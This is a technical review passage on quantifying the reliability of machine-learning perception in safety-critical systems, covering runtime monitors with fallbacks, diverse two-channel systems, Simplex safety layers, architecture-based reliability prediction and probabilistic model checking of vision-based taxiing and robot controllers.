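deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated this with 2,000 streams of 2,000 tasks each. The primary fails on 2% of tasks until the thousandth, and then its failure rate jumps to either 20% or 8%. The fallback fails on 1%. The monitor uses a sequential test, which adds up the evidence after every task and permits a small, fixed chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, the fallback handles the rest of the stream.

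| New failure rate | Streams with an alarm | Mean delay | Failures per stream, no monitor | Failures per stream, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 55 tasks | 219.9 | 40.6 |
| 8% | 45% | 490 tasks | 100.2 | 84.1 |

The small shift, to a failure rate of 8%, is much harder to detect than the shift to 20%. At the tolerated rate of 5%, eight failures in a hundred tasks could easily occur by chance, but twenty would be very unlikely. The small shift therefore causes more failures before the alarm, about 39 over a delay of 490 tasks, compared with about 11 over a delay of 55 tasks for the larger shift. In more than half the streams with the small shift, the monitor raises no alarm in the remaining thousand tasks, and the primary fails about 80 times.

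Fallback also uses resources when it works, such as a human reviewer's time. deVadoss expresses this loss per task as a fraction of the loss from one failure. Withdrawing the primary is worthwhile only if that fraction is below the primary's failure rate minus the fallback's, which is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 for the large shift and 0.07 for the small one. A regulator who counts only incidents would leave out the loss from reviews and always prefer withdrawal. If the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from a failure, the monitored system has a slightly higher total loss after the large shift than a system that keeps the bad primary (229.4 against 219.9), although it fails less than a fifth as often.

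All of these data are synthetic. Unlike most real monitors, the simulated one receives immediate, error-free feedback on whether each task failed. A bank may wait years to learn that a loan was a mistake, and if a car fails to detect an obstacle but doesn't hit it, the failure may never be discovered.

Drift also undermines monitors that judge single answers, because their alarm thresholds come from past failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound that includes the effect. For a monitor calibrated on $n$ recorded failures with a target miss rate $\delta$,

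$$P(\text{miss}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the old and new conditions. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 99 recorded failures, the bound is 0.06 if conditions have not changed, so coverage is at least 0.94. If the distance is 0.3, the guaranteed coverage is only 0.64. Nobody can measure the distance for conditions that have not yet occurred, so the last term is usually assumed. The safeguard itself can change the conditions, because braking more often puts a car in different situations.

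### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Emergency braking allows a simpler arrangement without a monitor, called a 1-out-of-2 system. The car brakes if either the detector or the radar check reports an obstacle, so the system misses an obstacle only if both do. It never discards a correct detection, but its probability of failure on demand (pfd) still depends on how often the two channels fail together, which remains hard to establish.

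Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this problem for systems that pair a complex channel with a much simpler one. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, where the main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. One could at least argue that the hard-wired system was free of faults, but nobody could plausibly claim that of the main system.

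They therefore describe the two channels by different kinds of quantity. Channel A, the complex one, has a pfd $p_A$. Channel B is either perfect, meaning that it will never fail on any demand however long it runs, or it is not, and $p_B$ is the probability that it is not. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. Hence

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

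The inequality comes from the deliberately conservative assumption that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The equality requires A's failure on a demand to be independent of B's imperfection, given the two probabilities. Imperfection is a fixed property of B that does not vary with the demand, so A's failure is evidence about the demand but not about whether B contains a fault. The failures of two fallible channels are not independent in this way, because a foggy demand is hard for both. With $p_A = 0.001$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the bound is 0.00001, and calculating it does not require measuring a covariance.

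$p_B$ is the probability that the fallback is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. The radar check in the running example misses 5% of obstacles, so it is imperfect and its $p_B$ is 1. The bound is then 0.01, the same as the detector's own pfd. The bound improves on that pfd only if there is some chance that the fallback will never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore reserve the result for strongly assured guards that use no machine learning, either to perceive or to act. Their example is a drone under AI control that must stay within a fixed block of airspace, where conventional navigation software can detect a violation and conventional guidance can take over. A self-driving car has no equally simple test for whether the road ahead is clear of pedestrians.

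The bound covers only missed demands. Either channel can also cause braking on an empty road, and Littlewood and Rushby use a separate probability that channel B is imperfect with respect to that kind of failure.

### Where the probability of perfection comes from

An obvious objection is that $p_B$ is a judgement, because a channel is either perfect or not and no run of tests yields a frequency of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby interpret $p_B$ as the share of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced, but nobody can draw a sample from that population. In practice, assessors form a degree of belief from formal proofs, inspection and failure-free tests. A proof establishes only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but admit that there is no experience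 of assessing such probabilities.

The assessors' beliefs can also reintroduce the dependence that the derivation removed. Someone who sees A fail in testing may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for mistakes that would defeat both channels, which makes the bound approximately $C + p_A p_B$. With their suggested $C$ of 0.00001 and the values above, the bound is 0.00002. Reducing both $p_A$ and $p_B$ tenfold would only roughly halve it, because $C$ would not change.

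They give a 2005 incident as an example of such a common mistake. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The fuel computer in charge could not transmit its commands to the pumps. An independent device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what made a fuel computer healthy, and this mistake disabled both the primary and its monitor.

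*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids estimating $C$ by using only an assessor's separate beliefs about each channel. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that $p_B$ is below 0.01. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong together, and A then always fails and B is imperfect. The system's expected pfd could therefore be as high as about 0.05, so without an estimate of $C$, two strong claims about the channels support only a very weak claim about the system.

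Additional beliefs tighten the bound. If the assessor is also certain that $p_A$ is below 0.001 and $p_B$ below 0.1, the formula gives about 0.000005 (the paper prints 0.00001 because of an arithmetic error). This ten-thousandfold improvement comes entirely from what the assessor is willing to call certain. A confidence statement is easier to obtain, because one can multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. With 95% confidence that $p_A$ is below 0.0001 and 90% confidence that $p_B$ is, one can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 0.00000001, but this does not limit how high the pfd could be in the remaining 15%.

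To give the model a firmer basis, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later replaced the possibly perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* points out that claims about perfection also help with single systems that must never fail in their lifetime. A perfect system survives any number of demands, whereas one with a pfd of 0.00001 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100,000 demands.

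The objection is valid, but it also applies to the alternatives. Assessors would usually also have to guess the covariance between two difficulty functions, and it is harder to say what evidence would bear on that guess. The bound is useful mainly because it moves the guess to a question that proofs and inspection can address.

### Faults that reach the safety layer

A simple fallback can be very reliable, but it tends to be crude. *Synergistic Simplex* analyses what happens if the fallback uses information from the learned components to become less crude.

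It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a safety layer without machine learning finds obstacles geometrically in data from a lidar (laser scanner) and stops the car if the learned detector has missed one. This method is guaranteed to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, which determines a maximum speed at which the car can always stop. For those obstacles and speeds, the event tree has $c = 1$ and $r_1 = 0$. But the safety layer has no lane information, so it also stops the car for objects beside the car's path.

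Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the learned lane detector. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and merely releases the throttle for those in the next. The danger is that a wrong lane boundary might lead it to dismiss an obstacle straight ahead. The analysis treats the software as a graph along whose arrows faults spread with certain probabilities. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a lane-detector fault makes the car's planning fail directly, $q_2$ the same for an obstacle-detector fault, and $q_3$ the probability that a lane-detector fault corrupts the safety layer. The probability that planning fails is then:

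| Design | Only obstacle detector faulty | Only lane detector faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | $q_2$ | $q_1$ | $q_1 + q_2 - q_1q_2$ |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | $q_1$ | $q_1$ |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | $q_1$ | $q_1 + q_2q_3 - q_1q_2q_3$ |

With invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the last column reads 0.86, 0.30 and 0.58. Borrowing the lanes loses no protection while the lane detector is right, but loses about half when both detectors are wrong. The paper describes this loss as acceptable because Perception Simplex never guaranteed safety in that case either. The guarantee is therefore no weaker, but the accident rate depends on all three columns.

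The simulated tests cover only the first column. They assume correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles, with ten runs of each configuration. When the learned detector missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected car hit it every time and the two protected cars never did. When the missed obstacle was in the next lane, where it was harmless, Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. These results are good evidence that Synergistic Simplex makes fewer unnecessary stops, but they provide no evidence about $q_3$.

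The analysis allows the safety layer to use only functions that are independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that no path of arrows in the graph leads from one function to the other. This rules out anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such as a shared image-processing stage, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer. Yet two functions can satisfy this definition and still share an upstream stage. A fault in that stage reaches the obstacle detector directly and the safety layer through lane detection, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. In the tests, a single end-to-end driving network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, and the outputs of one network usually share its early layers.

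Independence in the graph is also different from independence of failures. The table gives the probability of a planning failure given which detectors are faulty, but not how often both are faulty. Suppose each detector is wrong on 1% of demands. If they fail independently, both are wrong on 0.01% of demands, and with the invented values the borrowed lanes add 0.000028 to the system's pfd. If half of the obstacle detector's misses happen in the same snow or glare that hides the lane markings, both are wrong on 0.5% of demands, and the borrowed lanes add 0.0014, fifty times as much.

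## Predicting reliability from a model of the software architecture

A car's obstacle detector is one of many components that can fail. Others include the camera, the brake controller, the processors and the network between them, and a safeguard adds more. Architecture-based prediction models all of these components together to calculate the reliability of the whole system before anyone builds it. Engineers can then compare safeguards while the design is still easy to change.

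### Palladio and its reliability extension

*An Architectural View Type for Elasticity Modeling and Simulation* (2025) describes Palladio as a state-of-the-art approach to predicting software quality from architecture models early in design. *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (2026) explains that a Palladio model has five parts: a repository that lists the types of component, a system model that connects them, a resource environment that describes the computers and network links, an allocation model that places each component on a computer, and a usage model that describes what users ask of the system.

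An existing extension, PCM-Rel, adds failure probabilities for software steps, hardware and network connections. In one of Scheerer's illustrations, a processor runs for 150 hours on average before it fails and takes 8 hours to repair, so it is unavailable about 5% of the time. PCM-Rel goes through every pattern $\psi$ of working and failed hardware, calculates the chance that a use of the system succeeds under that pattern, and weights the results:

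$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{\psi} P(\psi)\,P(\text{success} \mid \psi)$$

A software step has one fixed failure probability in this scheme. Scheerer's method lets a learned component's failure probability vary with the operating conditions, in four steps:

1. The engineer chooses a safeguard from a catalogue of templates and marks the learned component in the architecture model. A program then rewrites the model. For an N-version system, it replaces the marked component with N versions and a voter.
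2. The engineer obtains a sensitivity model, which is a table of the learned component's success probability under each combination of conditions. The table comes from tests or, in a simple domain, from an expert.
3. For each combination, the tool looks up the component's failure probability, writes it into the architecture model and runs PCM-Rel.
4. The tool weights each result by how often that combination occurs, and adds them up.

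If $\varphi$ stands for a combination of conditions, the full calculation is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi) \sum_{\psi} P(\psi)\,P(\text{success} \mid \varphi, \psi)$$

This assumes that hardware failures are independent of the conditions, which is reasonable for brightness but less so for heat. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three levels each require 59,049 runs, so Scheerer suggests using coarser levels or sampling the combinations at random. Random sampling favours the likely combinations.

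### How a filter and an N-version system enter the model

The obstacle detector from the earlier sections misses 0.5% of obstacles by day and 5.5% at night. Suppose that one image in ten is blurred, both by day and at night. The table below gives an invented sensitivity model that matches these average miss rates. It also shows how two safeguards would change the model.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Single detector fails | Share after blur filter | N-version system fails |
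|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, sharp | 81% | 0.2% | 85.5% | 0.1% |
| Day, blurred | 9% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Night, sharp | 9% | 5% | 9.5% | 4% |
| Night, blurred | 1% | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |

Weighting the single detector's failures by the original shares gives its usual pfd of 0.01.

A filter in Scheerer's sense repairs the input instead of rejecting it. In the example, it sharpens half of all blurred images. Fewer blurred images then reach the detector, so the shares change but the detector's failure column does not. The pfd falls to 0.0084, and a filter that removed all blur would bring it to 0.0068. The calculation assumes that the detector handles a repaired image as well as one that was sharp from the start. Sharpening can leave artefacts that were not in the detector's training data, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

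Using an N-version system changes the whole failure column but not the shares, which here gives a pfd of 0.0071. In Scheerer's method, the new column comes from a second sensitivity analysis, this time of the combined versions, so someone must train the versions, connect them to a voter and test the result before the prediction can start. Multiplying the versions' separate failure probabilities within each row would avoid this, but it would miss any inputs in a row that are hard for more than one version. The method can therefore calculate how a measured improvement from voting affects the whole system, but it can't predict the size of that improvement.

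Filling in the table also takes a lot of data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that accurately estimating the failure probability of a reliable component takes large amounts of data, and that the remaining uncertainty has to be quantified. In a test set of 5,000 images with the shares above, only 50 would be both dark and blurred. Five misses among them would suggest a failure probability of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 22%.

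Scheerer notes that one could average the table into a single failure probability first and then run PCM-Rel once. The thesis keeps the rows separate so that the engineer can see which condition reduces reliability most. With one demand per trip, the two methods give exactly the same result. If a trip contains ten demands and the conditions stay the same throughout, the chance of detecting all ten obstacles is 0.916 when calculated row by row, but 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 when calculated from the average. The second figure is lower because averaging spreads the misses evenly over all trips, although they actually cluster in trips with bad conditions.

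### The steering-angle study

Scheerer tried the method on neural networks that predict a car's steering angle from a camera image. Two of them, Chauffeur and Rambo, came from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, and a third design averaged their outputs. The competition did not prescribe a software architecture, so Scheerer assembled a generic one from the literature, with components for sensor fusion, trajectory planning and vehicle control spread over six computers.

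The conditions were brightness (low, normal or strong) and blur (present or absent). The test set had 5,614 images with known steering angles. A program altered each image at random by blurring it, by adding or subtracting a constant from every pixel, or by doing both. Scheerer then calculated each network's root-mean-square error, RMSE, under each combination and converted it to a success probability:

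$$P(\text{success} \mid \varphi) = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}(\varphi)}{20 \times \text{average RMSE}}$$

Scheerer took the average over the networks and set the probability to zero if the formula would make it negative. Scheerer chose the factor of 20, and also assumed how often each combination of brightness and blur occurs, using the same frequencies for every design.

The second column below gives the predicted reliability of the whole system. The other two are recalculations from those figures.

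| Design | Predicted reliability | Implied success of the steering component | Reliability with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker single network | 0.9170 | 0.936 | 0.8542 |
| The same, with a perfect blur filter | 0.9183 | 0.937 | 0.8568 |
| Better single network | 0.9242 | 0.943 | 0.8686 |
| Both networks, averaged | 0.9372 | 0.957 | 0.8946 |
| Perfect component | 0.9798 | 1 | 0.9798 |

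Even with a perfect steering component, the system fails about 2% of the time because other parts fail. In every other case, the predicted reliability is close to 0.98 times the steering component's success probability. For this system, the architecture model therefore amounts to one constant factor. The model is useful for showing that no steering safeguard can raise reliability above about 0.98, but it does not affect which safeguard performs best.

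Averaging the networks looks worthwhile because it removes nearly a quarter of the better network's failures, though the sensitivity model already included this improvement before the prediction began. The perfect blur filter gains only 0.0013, and that gain would double if the assumed frequency of blur were doubled.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the factor of 20. A network whose error equals the average gets a success probability of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 by construction, whether the average error is half a degree or ten degrees. Halving the factor doubles every failure probability of the steering component and lowers the reliability of the weaker network's system from 0.917 to 0.854, although the networks are unchanged. The designs still rank in the same order.

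The ranking of the designs is stable partly because Scheerer assumed that the filter and the voter never fail. If the voter failed in 2% of runs, the averaged design would have a reliability of 0.9185 with a scaling factor of 20, which is worse than the better single network. With a factor of 10, its reliability would be 0.8767, compared with 0.8686 for that network. When a safeguard can itself fail, the scaling factor affects how much its failures matter relative to the steering errors, and so can change which design is preferable.

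An average error also doesn't measure how often a network fails. A network that is always wrong by one degree has the same RMSE as one that is wrong by ten degrees on 1% of images and exactly right on the rest. If the car can tolerate an error of five degrees, the first network never fails and the second fails on 1% of images. Counting the errors above a stated tolerance would have given a probability with a physical meaning.

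Scheerer defends the method as a way to compare designs early. Abstraction makes any prediction at that stage inaccurate, and engineers accept this because changes after deployment can be expensive. Accordingly, the validation checks whether more accurate steering networks lead to higher predicted system reliability, with an always-right and an always-wrong network as the extremes. The predictions pass, but the test is weak. The accuracy measure is one minus the RMSE on the unaltered images, and the success probabilities also come from RMSE, so the order could have changed only if a network that did well on ordinary images performed unusually badly on altered ones. The study did not compare its predictions with failures counted in a working system.

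The defence is reasonable for designs that differ only in the learned component. But an engineer choosing between a filter, a voter and a fallback, each with its own faults, needs failure probabilities on a common scale, which the steering study does not provide. The 0.9372 figure should certainly not appear in a safety claim.

### Systems that reconfigure themselves

The safeguards described so far are fixed parts of the design. A self-adaptive system changes its own structure while it runs, for example by switching on a blur filter when rain starts. In Scheerer's design, the system monitors the conditions and looks up the learned component's failure probability in the sensitivity model. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the system plans and carries out a change.

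Each change affects what happens next, so a single weighted sum is no longer enough. Scheerer's SimExp tool instead simulates many possible sequences of conditions. At each step it applies the adaptation strategy, predicts the reliability of the resulting architecture and assigns a score, such as +1 if the system meets its targets and −1 if it does not. The average total score across these sequences shows which strategy does better.

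The approach makes the strong assumption that once the monitored conditions are known, the image provides no further information about whether the component is wrong. Two images can both be dark and sharp, yet one may show a pedestrian in a white coat and the other a pedestrian in black. Scheerer concedes that brightness and sensor noise are too weak as conditions for a setting as varied as driving. A better condition would be whether the input lies in a region where someone has verified the network's answers, but checking this may take too long in a moving car.

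SimExp also leaves out the time and resources that an adaptation uses, so it would rate a change that comes too late to help as highly as one made in time.

In two of the case studies, SimExp produces the same results as existing simulators, which is stronger evidence than a preserved order. However, these studies involve a wireless sensor network and a load balancer, and compare quantities such as packet loss, energy use and response time. The agreement therefore supports the simulation procedure but does not show whether a sensitivity model describes a neural network correctly.

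### Four classes of assurance

Some systems are too complicated to model usefully at all. Scheerer sorts systems into four classes according to when engineers can establish that a required property, such as a given reliability, holds:

- Static analysability means that models of the system and its surroundings are good enough to predict the property at design time.
- Monitor analysability means that this works for only some of the states the system can be in, and that engineers must build run-time monitors for the others.
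- A-posteriori analysability means that no useful prediction is possible in advance. Engineers can assess the property only in operation, for example from the logs after a crash.
- Non-analysability means that they cannot establish the property even then.

The class depends on the environment and the property as well as on the software. A robot arm bolted to a workshop floor encounters few relevant conditions, and an expert may be able to list them. A car on public roads encounters so many that Scheerer uses self-driving as an example of an environment that is hard to model, even though the method's main reliability study is about steering a car.

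To choose a class, an engineer considers whether suitable models exist, whether they describe how the system and its environment affect each other, how much of the learned component's behaviour is observable, and whether the system is fail-safe. Scheerer calls the scheme preliminary and its criteria highly subjective. The definition of static analysability, for instance, requires an "acceptable degree of accuracy" but gives no threshold. Still, the classes could help prevent a team from presenting a design-time reliability estimate for a system whose environment nobody can describe.

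### From a system target to a model requirement

The calculation can also start from the reliability a system needs and work back to the performance its learned component must achieve. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network detected it in enough of the last twelve images.

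The number of images is limited because the warning must leave the pilot enough time to stop. The network must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. At the maximum taxiing speed of about 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft travels 46 metres if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting the images.

The safety assessment treats a malfunctioning alert as a minor hazard, with a permitted probability of 0.001 per flight hour. A fault tree divides this probability among the parts of the system. Adjusted for an average of two signs per flight and a flight of four hours, the maximum permitted probability of a sign detection failure is 0.0002 per taxi operation.

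Pai then lets six detections in twelve images confirm a sign, so the system misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If $m$ is the chance of missing the sign in one image and the images are independent,

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} m^i (1-m)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the target of 0.0002 when $m$ is about 0.124, so the network's true miss rate can be no higher than that. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests, which means the network must detect at least 90% of the signs in the images (a recall of 0.9). At a miss rate of 0.1, the formula gives a probability of 0.00005. An earlier analysis of the same system used a less exact formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, with five detections enough to confirm a sign. Under Pai's binomial formula, the system would then miss a sign with probability 0.0004, twice the target.

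The test set must be large enough to tell 0.1 from 0.124. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the tolerance $\epsilon$ and allows a probability $\delta$ of 0.001 that the measured error is off by more than that. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of the inputs, gives the number of samples:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \approx 26{,}393$$

These samples must be independent. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches to a sign would give about the right number of images but far fewer independent samples.

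The same problem affects the rule that combines the twelve images. A network that misses one image in ten can meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000 only because the formula treats the misses as independent. But consecutive images of one sign share sun, dirt and viewing angle. Suppose that the sun is low in 1% of approaches and the network misses 80% of the images in those approaches and 9.3% in the rest. The average miss rate is still 0.1, so the network meets Pai's requirement. But it misses at least seven images in nearly all of the low-sun approaches, so the system misses about 1% of all signs, about fifty times the target.

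Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but responds that the formula only sets requirements, which engineers must verify with realistic, correlated images. Those requirements include the original target of 0.0002 per taxi operation. This is a fair answer as long as the team tests whole approaches against that target. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction". The low-sun example shows that this claim is too strong, because a recall of 0.9 does not guarantee that the target is met. The recall figure works better as a threshold for rejecting poor networks early than as evidence that the system is safe.

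The analysis covers only missed signs. False alerts would add further requirements, and Pai says the present requirements are too optimistic without them. Pai also cites Scheerer, Take and Klamroth (2024), who later derived lower bounds on a neural network's reliability using conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a model's outputs on held-out data. Such a bound would be a better input to an architecture model than a scaled steering error.

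### When the conditions affect each other

Pai's fault tree and the usual fault-tree formulas treat the basic causes of failure as independent. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, examine the dependencies this ignores. Their example is a perception system with two redundant sensors, each with its own recognition software. One sensor has trouble with small or partly hidden objects, and the other with dense traffic and long distances. The data are illustrative and do not come from a real system.

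In the fault tree, the four conditions are independent. The Bayesian network adds two arrows, because dense traffic hides objects and small objects are easier to hide. It also lets each sensor and the component that combines them deviate by a few percent from strict AND and OR rules. Gansch and colleagues calculate two measures for each condition. Birnbaum importance is how much the probability of a missed object changes as the probability of the condition changes. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the probability of a missed object would fall if the condition never occurred.

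| Condition | Birnbaum importance (× 0.0001), fault tree | Birnbaum importance (× 0.0001), network | Risk reduction, fault tree | Risk reduction, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | 1.4 | 1.33 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | infinite | 3.59 |
| Long distance | 3.92 | 3.52 | infinite | 2.31 |

If traffic were never dense, the system would never miss an object according to the fault tree, but according to the network it would still miss a little over a quarter as many as before. By Birnbaum importance, hidden objects rank third in the fault tree and first in the network, mainly because traffic density affects both sensors in the network. Dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and disturbs the other, so it can defeat the redundancy.

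A smaller example from the same paper is relevant to sensitivity models. A camera-based detector misses 5.5% of objects. Adding a step that brightens every image raises the miss rate to 5.66%, although an engineer might expect the opposite because the records show fewer misses in bright scenes. Good weather had made those scenes both brighter and easier, while strong light by itself slightly harms detection. In the example, causal analysis leads instead to shifting images towards medium brightness, which lowers the miss rate to 5.39%.

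A sensitivity table compiled from ordinary road recordings would contain the same error, and would be most misleading about filters, which change the brightness of an image but not the weather in it. Scheerer's altered images avoid it because the program changes brightness and blur at random and leaves the rest of the scene the same.

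## Probabilistic model checking of a system in its environment

A probability of failure on demand treats each demand as a separate event. That suits a detector that has to notice one obstacle. But a network that steers a vehicle affects its own next input, because each output moves the vehicle and changes what the camera sees. One wrong output may do no harm if the next is right, but several in a row can take the vehicle off the road. The error rate per image does not show how often that happens.

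In probabilistic model checking, an engineer models the whole loop of camera, network, controller and vehicle as a Markov chain. A program called a model checker, such as PRISM, then computes the probability that the chain reaches a failure state, taking every possible path into account.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network, TaxiNet, uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

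The network and the images it might receive are far too complex to write into a Markov chain, so a table of probabilities replaces the camera and the network together. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the position into five bands and the heading into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it reported each band for each true one. These counts form a confusion matrix $C$. The probability that the network reports state $k'$ when the true state is $k$ is then

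$$\alpha(k,k') = \frac{C[k,k']}{\sum_{j} C[k,j]}$$

For the heading, the table is:

| True heading | Reported as left | Reported as straight | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the chain draws a reported position and heading from the tables, the controller chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight, and simple rules determine the aircraft's next band.

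The study also added a monitor called a run-time guard. The guard reads the values of neurons inside the network and rejects an image if they match patterns that accompanied large errors on a separate set of 5,554 images. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. For errors in the heading band, the counts imply a detection coverage of only 34% and a false alarm rate of 11%.

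Even so, the guard more than halves the probability of failure in the model. Over the first three moves from the centre line, the published PRISM code gives a probability of leaving the taxiway of 0.0091 without the guard and 0.0040 with it. The probability of turning too far falls from 0.017 to 0.0076. Nearly all the departures from the taxiway follow one path:

| Move | Probability without guard | Probability with guard |
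|---|---|---|
| From the centre, the aircraft turns right | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| It goes straight on instead of turning back | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| It goes straight on again and leaves the taxiway | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| All three | 0.0091 | 0.0039 |

A correct reading after the first or second move would have started to bring the aircraft back. The guard lowers the three probabilities by 11%, 25% and 35%. The model multiplies these probabilities, so their product falls by 57%.

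The tables are estimates from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. The intervals were narrower with the guard. But FACT could not analyse more than three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM analysed a run ten times as long in under a tenth of a second. To analyse even three moves with FACT, they left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as reporting "right" when the aircraft was heading left. A check on a smaller case suggested that this made little difference. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of images, and are valid only if the images are independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet.

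### Choosing a controller that uses the monitor

A guard can use a monitor to discard doubtful readings. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that instead keeps every reading and passes it to the controller with the monitor's verdict.

The method starts by running one or more checks, which it calls verifiers, on every image in a test set. One verifier passes an output if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. Another passes it if small changes to the input cannot change the answer. With $n$ verifiers there are $2^n$ combinations of verdicts $v$, and each gets its own confusion matrix $C_v$:

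$$P(\text{report } k' \text{ with verdicts } v \mid \text{true class } k) = \frac{C_v[k,k']}{\text{number of test inputs of class } k}$$

A program inserts these probabilities into a Markov chain that originally assumed perfect perception. The method then searches for controllers that meet the stated limits and offer the best trade-offs between the remaining goals.

In one case study, a robot must cross a warehouse as quickly as possible with at least a 90% chance of avoiding a collision. At each waypoint it can go on or wait. For one of the two classes, the network was right on 95% of the inputs that passed the confidence check but on only 50% of those that failed it, so it makes sense for the robot to act differently depending on the result of the check. In the other study, a car alerts an inattentive driver, with limits on both risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip. In both studies,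 the controllers that used verifiers came closer to the performance possible with perfect perception. The second verifier improved performance much less than the first.

Calinescu and colleagues compared this with a search that assumed the network was always right. The search's predictions differed considerably from what its controllers achieved, and in the driver study none of the predicted outcomes met both limits.

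They also prove that adding a verifier never makes the best available controller worse. In the event tree, a monitor with too many false alarms made the system less reliable because the system had to switch to the fallback after every alarm. A DeepDECS controller can instead ignore a useless verifier, or do the opposite of what a consistently wrong one recommends. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu et al., 2022), an earlier account of the method, acknowledges that the estimates are exact only for an infinitely large test set. With a finite test set, each extra verifier divides the same images among twice as many tables, and a worthless verifier can look informative by chance.

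DeepDECS also assumes that the test set represents operating conditions. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to choose a new controller during operation when the inputs change, but this controller still depends on an accurate table for the new conditions.

### When errors persist

Both methods draw each reading independently from the table, so, given the true state, an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Errors from real cameras are rarely independent in this way, as the low-sun example for Pai's sign detector showed.

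The effect can be enormous. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of images, and let $q$ be the chance that an error is followed by another. The probability that five given images in a row are all wrong is $0.01 \times q^4$. At ten images a second, this gives:

| Chance that an error follows an error | Five given images all wrong | How often a run of five or more errors starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.0000000001 | Once in 32 years |
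| 20% | 0.000016 | Once in about two hours |
| 50% | 0.0006 | 11 times an hour |
| 90% | 0.0066 | 24 times an hour |

A confusion matrix would be the same in all four rows because it counts each image separately. Estimating $q$ requires recordings of consecutive images.

The same assumption makes the taxiing guard look better than it is. If each new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take the very small probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well, but that probability follows from the independence assumption alone. If whatever spoilt the first image also spoilt the next nine, the system would abort at 17.9% of steps. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the camera tries again.

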